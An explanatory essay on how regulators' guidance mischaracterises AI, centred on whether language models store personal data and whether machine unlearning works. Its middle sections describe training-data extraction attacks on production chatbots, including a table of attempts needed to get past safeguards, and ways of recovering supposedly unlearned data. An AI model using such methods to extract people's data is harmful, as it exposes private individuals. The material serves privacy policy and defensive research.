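# How technical misconceptions in regulatory guidance shape AI governance outcomes

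## What counts as a technical misconception, and when does guidance bind?

Regulators often have to say how a law applies to a new technology before any court has ruled on the question. They do this through guidance, which includes opinions, circulars, guidelines and discussion papers. Much of the guidance on machine learning comes from data protection authorities, the public bodies that enforce privacy law in a country or region. Regulators writing guidance have to make assumptions about how the technology works, such as whether a model keeps the data it learned from, or whether a person who watches its output will catch its mistakes. Some of these assumptions have been wrong. A technical misconception is a factual claim or assumption about how a technology works that the evidence contradicts. It can do harm even when everyone acts in good faith. A company may build a safeguard that does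 nothing or drop a useful product for no reason, and people may rely on a protection that does not exist.

### Models and the systems around them

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To sort spam without it, a programmer would write rules, such as a list of suspicious words. With machine learning, engineers collect many thousands of messages that people have marked as spam or harmless, and a training procedure finds the pattern. The result is a model, in essence a very long formula full of adjustable numbers called weights (or "parameters" in many official documents). Training begins with more or less random weights. The procedure runs an example through the formula, measures how far the result is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with more examples, often millions of times. If all goes well, the formula also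 gives good answers for messages outside the training data.

A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, is trained by the same procedure, but to predict the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it. It typically has billions of weights. From the user's request, called the prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The text that builds up is the output. The weights normally change only when the developer trains the model again, not when it answers questions.

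An AI system consists of a model and the ordinary software around it. That software includes instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's prompt, perhaps a search tool and a store of earlier conversations, and often an output filter, which blocks or alters certain answers. A statement can be true of the system and false of the model. For example, a chatbot that greets a returning user by name has usually fetched the name from stored conversations, and the model's weights do not contain it. A chatbot may decline to give out someone's address because a filter blocks the answer, while the address remains recoverable from the weights. When the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), consulted on generative AI, developers offered output filters as a way to honour people's rights over their data. The ICO's *Response to the consultation series on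 generative AI* (2024) warns that filters may be insufficient because they "do not actually remove the data from the model".

### Why companies follow guidance that does not bind them

A legislature passes a statute and courts enforce it, whereas an authority writes guidance on its own to explain how it reads the statute and intends to use its powers. According to the European Commission's *Disclaimer* on its own advice pages, only the text of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has legal force, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it with binding effect. A document such as the 2024 discussion paper on language models from Hamburg's data protection authority therefore creates no duty for anyone.

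American law makes a similar distinction. A federal agency must generally publish a draft and take comments before issuing a binding regulation, but it can issue guidance without doing so. In *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo cites estimates that an agency's guidance runs to twenty, forty or even two hundred times as many pages as its regulations.

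Companies still follow much of this guidance. Parrillo interviewed 135 people in eight regulatory fields, including officials, industry lawyers, executives and campaigners, and found that the pressure to comply is often overwhelming, which Parrillo attributes to how regulation works. Some firms need an agency's approval before they can sell a product, and waiting costs them more than obeying. Others are inspected constantly, know that an inspector will eventually find some fault, and follow guidance to build goodwill. Many employ compliance officers, whose training and career prospects give them reasons to stay on good terms with the regulator. Firms that fear prosecution also weigh the odds of getting caught, the cost of a proceeding even if they win, and the size of the penalty.

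These pressures vary by field. Parrillo counts the US Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection work among the areas where firms have weak incentives to follow guidance. Under the GDPR, a company generally needs no licence to train a model, so the risk of a fine of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover explains why firms follow guidance better than the need for approval does.

Firms also want regulatory certainty. *Uncovering the Hidden World of Administrative Guidance* (Rubin, 2022) quotes one of Parrillo's informants as saying, "Tell [me] what I can do and what I can't do." The ICO's respondents likewise named regulatory certainty more often than any other benefit. The Commission offers this certainty for the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Its guidelines are not legally binding, but they set out the interpretation that will guide its enforcement, according to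 the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission also encourages cooperation by promising help with compliance to all providers and "especially Code of Practice signatories", meaning companies that sign up to a voluntary code. This promise appears in a notice reproduced by SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre, in *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

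Guidance gains further weight when others republish it, audit against it or write it into contracts. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities and issues joint guidance, surveyed its members on how they use its guidelines. According to its annual report for 2025 (EDPB, 2026), most of the eighteen authorities that replied publish the guidelines unmodified, while a few write their own national versions instead. When European authorities jointly examined how organisations answer people who ask to see their data, they checked whether the organisations knew and followed the EDPB's guidelines on the subject. Some AI developers told the ICO that they use licences and terms of use to keep their customers within the law, and the ICO replied that such documents must contain effective data protection requirements. Non-binding guidance may well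 become binding on a customer through these terms.

A company that thinks a sentence in regulatory guidance is mistaken will struggle to get a court to review it. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, asked the EU's General Court to annul a European Data Protection Board (EDPB) opinion on "consent or pay", the practice of making users choose between targeted advertising and a fee. The court dismissed the challenge in 2025 because the opinion "does not produce binding legal effects vis-à-vis third parties" (quoted in MLex, *Meta's appeal against EU privacy watchdogs' 'consent or pay' opinion rejected*, 2025). The EDPB listed Meta's appeal as ongoing in its annual report. Companies can more easily challenge the EDPB's binding decisions, which settle disputes between national authorities about a particular company. In a case that WhatsApp brought, the Court of Justice of the European Union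 (2026) held that such a decision is open to challenge. But the EDPB adopted no binding decisions in 2025.

The legal commentator Mikołaj Barczentewicz, in *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR*, calls the result "quasi-legislation without accountability". The criticism is partly fair. A company can still contest a guideline indirectly, by waiting until an authority relies on it in a decision and then appealing, but few will choose to do that. Barczentewicz also attributes the EDPB's conduct to ideology, but the evidence for this is thinner. The General Court read "should" and "should not" in the opinion as a call for careful thought and found that the opinion made no blanket condemnation. The EDPB also invites public comment on its draft guidelines before adopting them, which gives engineers a chance to object.

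Parrillo found little bad faith among American officials either, but he did find them slow to grant exceptions, often for legitimate reasons. A firm's competitors protest when it gets special treatment, and one exception leads to more requests. A company may therefore convince an official that a guideline misdescribes its product and still not get an exception.

### Five verdicts on a disputed statement

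An engineer can object to a regulator's statement for several reasons, only some of which are technical errors in the statement. Suppose an authority publishes guidance on AI in hospitals.

Suppose a regulator's guidance says that a scan-reading model with frozen weights will adapt by itself when a hospital buys a new scanner, so nobody needs to test it again. That is a *factual error when written*, which specialists could have corrected on the day the guidance appeared.

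In an older guideline, dated 2015, the same authority claimed in effect that software could not write a discharge letter that a doctor would mistake for a colleague's. It concluded that hospitals need not ask who wrote a letter. The claim was true of software in 2015, but language models have since made it false. It is therefore a *claim overtaken by later evidence*, and if the authority is at fault, it is for leaving the claim in force.

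In a leaflet for patients, the authority says that the model "reads the doctor's notes word by word". Strictly, the software cuts the notes into fragments, many shorter than a word, and turns these into numbers. This is a *simplification that does no harm*, because no duty, test or decision depends on the difference.

The authority also writes that a model's guess that a patient has diabetes counts as health data even when the guess is wrong. This is a *legal or moral choice that looks like a technical claim*. The authority is deciding whom the law should protect, and a person can lose a job or an insurance policy over a false guess as easily as over a true one. An engineer might object that a wrong guess contains no information about the patient's health, but no experiment could settle whether the law should treat it as health data.

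Finally, the authority tells suppliers that within three years every machine-written entry in a patient's record must carry a mark that survives copying and retyping. It adds that no existing method can do this. The authority understands the technology and is betting that pressure will improve it, so this is a *demand made knowingly to force better technology*. If the technology doesn't improve enough, the demand will have been poor policy, but it still won't have rested on a misconception.

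Real documents are harder to classify. A possible error should be judged against what specialists had shown when the authority wrote. To count as a knowing demand, a document needs some sign that the authority saw the gap between what it asked for and what was technically possible. If it asks for the impossible without such a sign, the authority more likely made an error. The ICO gave a clear sign in 2024, when it conceded that several safeguards it had proposed, including text watermarking, may have technical limitations or lack robust testing, then said that it expects the industry to come up with "novel solutions".

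Whether a simplification is harmless depends on how it is used. The leaflet's phrase is no longer harmless if a hospital pastes it into a purchasing contract as a specification. A legal choice can also rest on a factual premise. If the authority defends its rule on health data by claiming that such guesses are nearly always right, anyone may check that claim, and the rule could stand even if the claim proved false. The verdicts therefore apply to single statements, and one document can easily receive three or four of them.

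The hardest cases involve words that have both an engineering and a legal meaning, such as "store", "anonymous" and "explain". Two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model stores a name, because one is describing the weights and the other is asking who should be responsible for them.

### Regulators' own lists of misconceptions

Several regulators have published corrections of common false beliefs about AI. The best known is probably *10 Misunderstandings About Machine Learning*, which the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) wrote in 2022 with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the body that oversees privacy in EU institutions. They had issued [a similar list](#) on anonymisation the year before.

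One of the ten entries deals with the belief that models improve by themselves once they are in use. The two authorities answer that a model learns nothing from new data after its training stops. Its accuracy may well decline, either because the incoming data change or because people come to interpret the same data differently, so its operator has to keep checking its accuracy.

Another entry rejects the idea that machine learning needs error-free training data. The authorities explain that a large dataset can absorb occasional wrong records if its overall quality is high enough. That holds for scattered errors, but errors that all lean in the same direction do not cancel out. Elsewhere in the list, the authorities give an example of lopsided data: a model that learns from the profiles of past chief executives will favour men.

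The entry on explanation is less well supported. The AEPD and the EDPS reject the belief that nobody can explain a model's decisions, and assert that a well-designed model can produce decisions "understandable to all relevant stakeholders". They cite methods that show, for instance, how a particular input affected a particular result. Such methods exist, but they do not guarantee that a patient or a judge will understand the decision.

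The list, which is meant to correct misconceptions, is also out of date on one point. Its introduction describes machine learning as a tool for "specific and limited problems" such as classification and prediction. That description fit most of the products companies were buying in 2022, but it does not fit the general-purpose models for which the Commission now writes separate guidelines.

The AEPD and the EDPS do not say who holds the ten beliefs, though they complain in passing about vendors who advertise AI without specifying what type. A post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, *Data protection regulators publish myth busting guidance on machine learning* (2022), presents their paper as help for lawyers and compliance staff.

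The ICO is more direct about whose errors it is correcting. Its list of seven misconceptions grew out of consultation replies from 192 organisations and 22 members of the public. Many developers claimed that they processed personal data only incidentally and unintentionally, and the ICO answered that the law applies regardless of intention. Some respondents argued that data protection law should not complicate the development of generative AI, and the ICO replied that there is no exemption for AI. Both answers concern the law, as do most of the other entries, such as the reminder that "personal data" is a broader term than the "personally identifiable information" on which many companies focus.

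Only one of the seven misconceptions is mainly about how the technology works. Some developers had argued that their models do not "store" personal data. The ICO replied that models may embed training data in a form that allows someone to retrieve it, and that when and how this happens needs further research. The AEPD's *Addressing misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the British list for Spanish readers, is slightly less cautious. It says "the reality is" that models can retain such information and that it is retrievable in some cases, and it omits the call for more research. *Debunking data protection myths about AI*, by the ICO's policy manager, Ignatidou (2025), also addresses the storage argument and likewise calls the area complex. Its list includes beliefs of the general public, such as the fear that people have no control over the use of their data for training.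 Data protection authorities have since found that they do not all agree on the storage question.

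## Does a language model store personal data?

The GDPR gives people rights over personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a language model's weights contain such data, anyone who keeps a copy of the model needs a legal basis for doing so, and people may be able to demand that the developer delete the data about them. If the weights contain none, the law covers only what users type into the chatbot and what it replies.

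In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, concluded that the weights contain none. The HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* is a ten-page discussion paper built around three theses:

1. Storing a language model does not count as processing personal data, because the model holds none.
2. People's rights to see, correct or erase their data cannot apply to the model itself, though they do apply to the input and output of the system around it.
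3. Developers must obey the law when they train on personal data, but if they break it, others may still lawfully use the model.

If someone types their own name into a company's chatbot and gets back a false claim about themselves, under the second thesis they can make the company disclose, correct or erase the input and the output. But they cannot make anyone change the model, even if it would produce the same falsehood for the next user. The third thesis protects companies that buy a model and later learn that the developer trained it unlawfully. They may keep using it, because the violation is the developer's alone. The HmbBfDI still advises these companies to install filters against the extraction of training data, which is sensible but seems inconsistent with the claim that the model holds no personal data.

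### From "Mia Müller" to "no personal data"

The HmbBfDI's argument begins with tokens, the fragments that software cuts a text into before a model processes it. Its example is the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), which becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. The tokens "M" and "ogen" also appear in many other sentences. Each token has a number, which the model converts into a vector, a long list of values such as −0.74, 0.42 and −0.53. Training adjusts these values until the vectors reflect which tokens tend to occur together.

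The HmbBfDI therefore argues that the name "Mia Müller" is nowhere in the model. The model contains only a tendency for "ller" to follow "Mü" more often than "he" does (which would give "Mühe", the German for effort). In the HmbBfDI's view, this tendency is a fact about the German language from which nobody can learn anything about a woman called Mia Müller. It concludes that the model stores no personal data, because fragments and tendencies do not relate to a person.

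The point about fragments would also imply that an ordinary text file does not contain the name. The file stores a number for each character, 77 for "M", 105 for "i" and 97 for "a", and the same numbers are used for every other word with those letters. But an address book on a laptop does contain personal data, because the order of the numbers encodes the names.

A better version of the argument would be that a file records the order outright, whereas a model records only tendencies. That argument would depend on how strong the tendencies are, and the HmbBfDI's example is misleading on this point because it considers only one token and its neighbour. A language model works from the whole text so far, which can run to many thousands of tokens, and the vectors are only the first stage of that computation. Suppose the text so far gives Mia Müller's name, town and employer, and then the word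 "telephone". If her ten-digit number was in the training data and the model now assigns a probability of 90 per cent to each correct digit, it will write out the whole number about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). A random guess would be correct about once in ten billion tries.

Researchers call this memorisation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines it as the encoding of specific training sequences in the weights, such that the model gives them very high probability. It is a by-product of ordinary training, which raises the probability the model gives to its training text. Learning grammar makes a common phrase more probable, but a telephone number follows no grammar, so the model can make it much more probable only by encoding the number itself in the weights.

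Some critics had compared a model's weights to an encrypted text, which remains personal data for anyone who has the key. The HmbBfDI correctly answers in a footnote that encryption matches each plaintext with exactly one ciphertext, so the right key recovers the whole text, while no key restores a model's training data in full. In Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024), Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, says that a model trained on a huge part of the internet could hardly memorise it all without a historic advance in data compression, but that it may still store individual pieces. If those pieces name people, those people still have reason to care who reads them.

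The HmbBfDI goes further and states that a language model's output is always newly created and never simply reproduces something stored. That was false when written. Researchers had been publishing counterexamples since 2020, and the HmbBfDI cites two of their papers in its footnotes.

### What researchers have recovered

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some had appeared in only one training document. The recovered text made up only about 0.00001 per cent of the training data, but the researchers had to confirm each match by hand with web searches, which limited how much they could check.

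Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the check by generating a billion tokens from each of nine models with public training data and searching that data for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. To choose the threshold, they looked at news articles too recent to be in the datasets, found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that figure. Copied passages made up between 0.16 and 1.4 per cent of the output, and each model produced hundreds of thousands or millions of different ones.

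These results contradict the HmbBfDI's description of reproduction as something seen in models that a developer has fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a specific task. The nine models were base models, which have not been fine-tuned. In ChatGPT, fine-tuning made the copying harder to see. At first only 0.02 per cent of its output matched known text, against at least 0.85 per cent for a presumably comparable OpenAI model that was not tuned for conversation. Nasr and colleagues then made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and, for $200 in fees, recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The method worked on that one model, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing it.

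The press made the result sound worse than it was. Bloomberg Tax reported that the researchers had got ChatGPT to divulge "10,000 examples of identifiable data", but the 10,000 passages included computer code, poems, bibliographies and terms of service. Nasr and colleagues report personal details of dozens of people. They also examined 15,000 outputs for personal information and found memorised examples in 16.9 per cent. That share looks high for a few dozen people, perhaps because the count included web links and fax numbers, many of which belong to organisations. Still, ChatGPT did reproduce a person's e-mail signature with contact details, and even one such example refutes the claim that a model cannot contain personal data.

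The HmbBfDI knew of the $200 figure and objected that it covers only the queries, not the researchers' expertise, time and pay, or the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text. (The HmbBfDI also puts the number of queries at 25 million, which it seems to have taken from a test of a different model.) The objection is partly fair, since the comparison and the rest of the computing took three weeks on a very large machine. But most of that effort went into proving, to a scientific standard, that the text came from training data. Someone who only wants a telephone number doesn't need that proof, because they can check the number by dialing it.

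The HmbBfDI also maintains that current attacks require access to the original training data. But Nasr and colleagues had no access to OpenAI's training data, so they compared the model's outputs with public collections of web text instead. When they searched the web by hand for a sample of 494 outputs, they found nearly twice as many matches as they had found in those collections.

Later work recovered much longer texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper and colleagues, 2025) studied models whose weights anyone can download. Given only a short opening, one of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, produced nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tried the same with four commercial systems that have safeguards against such extraction, counting only near-exact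 passages of at least 100 words. The table shows the best run on that book for each system, from tests in August and September 2025.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Attempts needed to get past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

Most of the other runs recovered 10 per cent of a book or less, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The companies have since released newer models, so we can't infer from these figures what a chatbot would output today. The results do show that weights can hold very long texts almost exactly, and that two widely used systems had no effective barrier against extracting one. The claim of disproportionate effort was debatable in 2024 and is weaker now.

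The evidence from books is limited, however, because a bestseller appears in training data many times, in copies and quotations, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. A private person's address may appear only once. The passages GPT-2 reproduced from single documents and the contact details ChatGPT reproduced are more relevant to the legal question, but those models are old. None of these studies measures how much personal data a current model retains.

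The HmbBfDI was right to warn that a model's output may match its training data by coincidence, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) supports the warning. When a user asks a capable model to repeat a passage, it does so about as reliably whether or not the passage was in its training data, because it is copying from the request. Reproduction alone therefore doesn't show that the model memorised the passage. A sound test measures the probability the model assigns to comparable text it never trained on, and counts a passage as memorised only if its probability is clearly higher.

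### The case for Hamburg's legal view

Whether information "relates to" a person is a legal question, which the HmbBfDI addresses through rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. The court has treated internet addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, and each of these points to a particular person or to something that person did or owns. The HmbBfDI argues that a model's weights do not. It adds that the court counts only lawful means of identification that take no disproportionate effort, and that an extraction attack might break German criminal law. This part of the argument is a legal judgement, which could stand even though models memorise training data if a court decided that rare and laborious extraction should not bring a whole model under the GDPR. But it cannot rest on the false premise that training removes every reference to individuals.

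The Danish data protection authority had reached the same conclusion in October 2023, in guidelines for public bodies that the HmbBfDI cites. It compared a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only conclusions and aggregated figures. The comparison works for figures such as the average salary of 5,000 nurses, but a memorised passage is more like the average for a department with one employee, which is that person's salary.

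Another dispute is whether an authority must prove that a model contains personal data before it can act. Markus Wünschelbaum, an adviser to the Hamburg commissioner speaking in a personal capacity, told Bloomberg Tax that the GDPR has no category of probable personal data. In his view, an authority cannot fine a company just because it thinks a model might contain personal data. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems replied that this is true of fines but not of orders to stop using, delete or correct data. Schrems has the stronger argument about such orders. If an authority had to prove memorisation before acting, it would depend on the developer, who has the weights and the training data but little reason to look for it.

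In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), Nolte, Finck and Meding reject both the Danish and the Hamburg positions. They point out that the format of information is irrelevant under the GDPR. A compressed photograph, for example, is personal data even though nobody can read the file directly. They also point out that a model, unlike a statistical report, produces answers to questions about a named person. They add that inaccurate data can still be personal, so a model's tendency to get facts wrong does not show that it stores no personal data.

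Their remaining argument rests on an experiment in which they edited the weights of a small model, GPT-J 6B, so that it gave the US president's last name as Macron instead of Trump. When they reworded the question, the model still answered Trump. They take this to show that personal data is stored in the weights and can be edited there. The experiment shows that the weights encode facts about a person, but a president's name appears in a great many documents, so the result is little evidence about people who were mentioned only once. From these arguments, they conclude that a model is itself personal data if someone could extract such data by reasonably likely means. In that case, even uploading the model to a public website requires a legal basis.

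### The European and Californian answers

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB to settle the question because the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued that December, contradicts the Hamburg theses. The EDPB found that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, represented as mathematical objects, and that information can still relate to a person in this encoded form. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities have to judge each model separately.

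A model passes the EDPB's test for anonymity if there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody could extract a person's data from it directly or obtain the data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. This must hold for every person whose data was used in training. The authority must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. It should also consider people with direct access to the weights, so a developer cannot rely on an output filter alone. The developer must supply the evidence, which answers Wünschelbaum's worry about proof.

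The EDPB's factual account cites many of the extraction studies and claims no more than they support. Its test is harder to apply, because the EDPB sets no numerical limit for "insignificant" and a developer who trained on much of the public web can hardly check the risk for everyone named there. The EDPB refers authorities to a 2014 opinion on anonymisation for further criteria, and it issued new guidelines on that subject in 2026. Nolte and colleagues read the EDPB's opinion on AI models as implying that most models trained on personal data are personal data themselves. That reading goes a little beyond the text, though the EDPB does expect most models to need a thorough evaluation before anyone can call them anonymous.

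The EDPB also departs from Hamburg on unlawful training. An authority may fine the developer, or order it to erase part of the training data, the whole dataset or, where that is proportionate, the model itself. What happens to later use depends on who uses the model and what remains in it:

- If the developer uses a model that still contains personal data, the authority decides case by case how far the original violation affects that use. Many developers rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that weighs a company's aims against people's rights, and the violation then counts against them in the weighing.
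- If another company uses such a model, it should first have made an appropriate check that the developer trained it lawfully. It might ask where the data came from, for example, and whether a court or authority has found a violation.
- If the developer has made the model anonymous and can demonstrate it, the earlier violation does not affect later use.

The last case preserves part of Hamburg's third thesis, but a company now needs evidence for what the HmbBfDI had told it to assume. By Christmas 2024, a firm that had relied on the thesis that autumn without questioning its supplier needed to start doing so.

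California took the opposite position from Hamburg. In August 2024, Bloomberg Tax reported that California legislators were considering an amendment to the state's consumer privacy law. Under the amendment, enacted that September, personal information can exist in any digital format, including AI systems "capable of outputting" it. The rule avoids the dispute about tokens because it depends on what a system can produce. But it does not specify which part of the system contains the information, so a developer could argue that the rule does not cover a system with an output filter.

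Courts have disagreed on a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in the music rights society GEMA's case against OpenAI that song lyrics memorised in a model can be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published their results. Also that November, the High Court in London ruled in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that the image generator Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy, because it does not store the pictures it was trained on.

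### Where Hamburg stands now

The Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) no longer applies its theses. Its activity report for 2025, *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), describes them as an early contribution to a debate and states that the EDPB's opinion, which the authority helped to draft, has replaced them. The authority does not concede a factual error. It explains that the theses distinguished the model as an engine from the AI system as the vehicle, and that the risks to people come mainly from the vehicle. It also complains that a company can hardly ever show that a large language model was lawfully trained, since the training data usually come from freely available internet sources.

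The HmbBfDI has changed its practice more than its explanation. In a review completed in October 2025, it assessed LLMoin, a chatbot for public administration, against the EDPB's opinion. It concluded that, for internal use by a restricted group of staff, the filters and built-in instructions sufficiently limited the risk that someone could extract personal data from the language model.

The HmbBfDI may have dropped the theses earlier and more openly than its report suggests. In May 2025 it gave expert testimony to a court in Cologne, where a consumer organisation was trying to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of Facebook and Instagram users. According to Pesch (2025), a submission to the German federal data protection authority's consultation on memorised data, two independent sources report that the HmbBfDI expressly gave up its earlier view at the hearing. The HmbBfDI's own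 account of the hearing does not mention this. The court let Meta go ahead, and at the end of its account the HmbBfDI complains that the data of millions of users have flowed irrevocably into the model, which would make little sense under the first thesis.

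## Can a trained model delete what it learned?

If a model's weights contain personal data, the people it relates to may ask the developer to delete that data. The GDPR's right to erasure (or "right to be forgotten") applies when, for example, someone withdraws consent or a company collected the data unlawfully. The company normally has a month to respond. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days, which they can extend to 90.

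Rules like these fit a database well. A shop keeps a row for each customer and finds it by customer number. When a customer asks for erasure, the shop deletes that row without changing the others. An inspector can search the table to confirm that the row is gone.

A model does not store each training example in a separate place in its weights. Each example shifts many weights slightly, and later examples shift the same weights again. Suppose a web page about Mia Müller moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.52, then a recipe moves it to 0.49 and a football report moves it to 0.53. No identifiable part of that final number comes from her page. Subtracting the 0.02 her page added would not undo its effect, because without the page, the recipe and the report would have started from a different number and moved it by different amounts. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Machine Unlearning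 Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly locate and delete a single training example in a model's weights.

Since about 2016, engineers and policymakers have hoped that this problem would be solved by machine unlearning, a set of methods meant to remove the effect of chosen training data without retraining the model from scratch.

### Training again, in whole or in part

The surest way to delete someone's data is to remove the documents about them from the training data and train a new model from random weights, because documents left out of training cannot influence the new model. But the developer may miss some, since a search for a name won't find a forum post written under a pseudonym. It is also unclear what a deletion request covers. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's photographs should include family pictures, or pictures where the person appears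 only in the background.

An outsider would struggle to confirm that a document is gone by prompting the new model. Training involves chance, so two models trained on the same data can give different answers, and a changed answer doesn't prove that the document was removed. An auditor would need the training data and the developer's records of the training run.

Retraining a large language model for every deletion request would be far too expensive. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, therefore suggests retraining periodically and handling many requests at once, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. Developers already release new models regularly, which makes this more practical. But it only works if they train each new model from scratch, because further training of the old weights would carry over the influence of the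 deleted data. Customers also have to stop using the old version, and the CNIL suggests that developers require this in their contracts.

A developer can reduce the computation needed to retrain after a deletion by dividing the training data in advance. Suppose a hospital randomly divides a million patient records into ten shards of 100,000 and trains a separate model on each. For a new patient, all ten models make a prediction and the hospital uses the majority result. When a former patient asks for erasure, the hospital finds the shard that holds the record, deletes the record, and retrains that shard's model on the remaining 99,999. The other nine models can stay as they are because they were not trained on the record. The deletion is as complete as with full retraining but takes about a tenth of the computation, and an auditor can check it using the list of shards and the training log.

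Sharding saves less retraining as deletion requests accumulate. If ten patients ask at once, each shard has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing none of their records, so the hospital has to retrain six or seven of the ten models on average. With fifty requests, it will usually have to retrain all ten.

The method has worse problems with language models. Each of the ten models learns from only a tenth of the text, which makes it less capable, and running all ten for every answer takes more computation than running one. A person who appears on many web pages will probably turn up in several shards. Developers also have to choose the method before training and, as Bogen and colleagues point out, cannot apply it to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B.

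### Changing the weights afterwards

Most unlearning research on language models therefore studies approximate methods, which adjust the weights of the finished model. In a simple version, the developer runs training in reverse on the documents to be forgotten, so that each step lowers the probability of the text instead of raising it. The developer also trains the model on other text to keep it useful. Some approximate methods come with a mathematical proof that the result resembles a retrained model, but researchers developed nearly all of those for simpler models that sort things into fixed categories.

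Without such a proof, researchers judge success by asking the model about the deleted material. A model can pass this test and still contain the information. Quantisation, which companies routinely use to save memory by storing each weight less precisely, can reveal it. With 4 bits per weight, each weight can take only sixteen values. If these lie 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.42 to 0.39, both numbers round to 0.4 and the change disappears. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) examined unlearning methods that try to keep the model useful. On average, the models retained 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after rounding to 4 bits.

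Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, found the same weakness when they tested seven deletion methods on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Models that had passed a deletion audit at 16 bits reproduced forgotten content when their weights were rounded to 4 bits, but not when they were rounded to 8. No method achieved all three of strong forgetting, a useful model and resistance to rounding. An authority that accepts such an audit should therefore require the company to test the version it runs.

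Further training can also bring the information back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2025), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts the models had supposedly forgotten, then tested them on other forgotten facts that could not be inferred from the first set. The models regained 88 per cent of their original accuracy. The retraining could not have taught them the second set of facts, so those facts must still have been in the weights. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that recovers private information from the scores a model gives to possible next fragments of text, without retraining the model or needing access to its internals.

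Some newer methods hold up better. The method in *KUDA* (2026) largely kept its effect at 8 and 4 bits, though it made the model somewhat less useful. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) claims similar success, but its results are mixed. At 4 bits, verbatim recall of the Harry Potter books stayed below 1 on a scale of 100. Verbatim recall of news articles rose from about 1 to 6, and knowledge of their content from about 19 to 29.

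Rounding disturbs all of a model's answers, so a change after rounding is not always a recovered memory. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore counts a change as recovery only if answers to comparable control questions do not shift by a similar amount. The failure under rounding may well be fixable. But a model that withstands the known attacks may still fail the next one, so these tests can show more easily that unlearning failed than that it worked. They also rely heavily on novels, news articles and biographies, so the caution about evidence from bestsellers applies here too.

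Honouring one person's deletion request might also expose other people's data. Pesch, a law professor in Erlangen, warns that removing one person's data from a language model may make the remaining data easier to extract.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

As the ICO warned, an output filter does not remove data from the model. Anyone can test a filter by asking questions, but a blocked answer does not show whether the weights still contain the data, and a rephrased question may get past it. The operator also has to keep the name or telephone number that the filter is supposed to block, even though the request was to delete it.

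Bogen and colleagues argue that much of the confusion about unlearning comes from conflating removal, which means that certain data no longer influence the weights, with suppression, which means that certain content no longer appears in the output. A filter suppresses content without removing the data's influence on the weights. Conversely, a model retrained without any document containing a particular telephone number could still produce that number, because it has learned what telephone numbers look like.

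Their health example is more troubling. Suppose a developer removes everything about one woman from the training data and retrains the model. The new model has still learned from thousands of people of similar age, occupation and neighbourhood. If a user enters those details about her, the model may correctly infer that she has a particular illness. The developer has no record about her left to delete, and can only suppress the output.

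Whether the right remedy is to remove data or suppress output depends on the complaint. Someone who objects that a company used their photographs without consent wants removal, and may not care what the model says about them. Someone whom a chatbot calls a criminal wants it to stop. EU law already accepts suppression for search engines. People can require a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name, while the web page stays online. Bogen and colleagues see output suppression as the closest parallel to this. A regulator who accepts a filter as a remedy therefore makes a technical error only if they believe the filter has deleted the data.

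### Blocked names and false accusations

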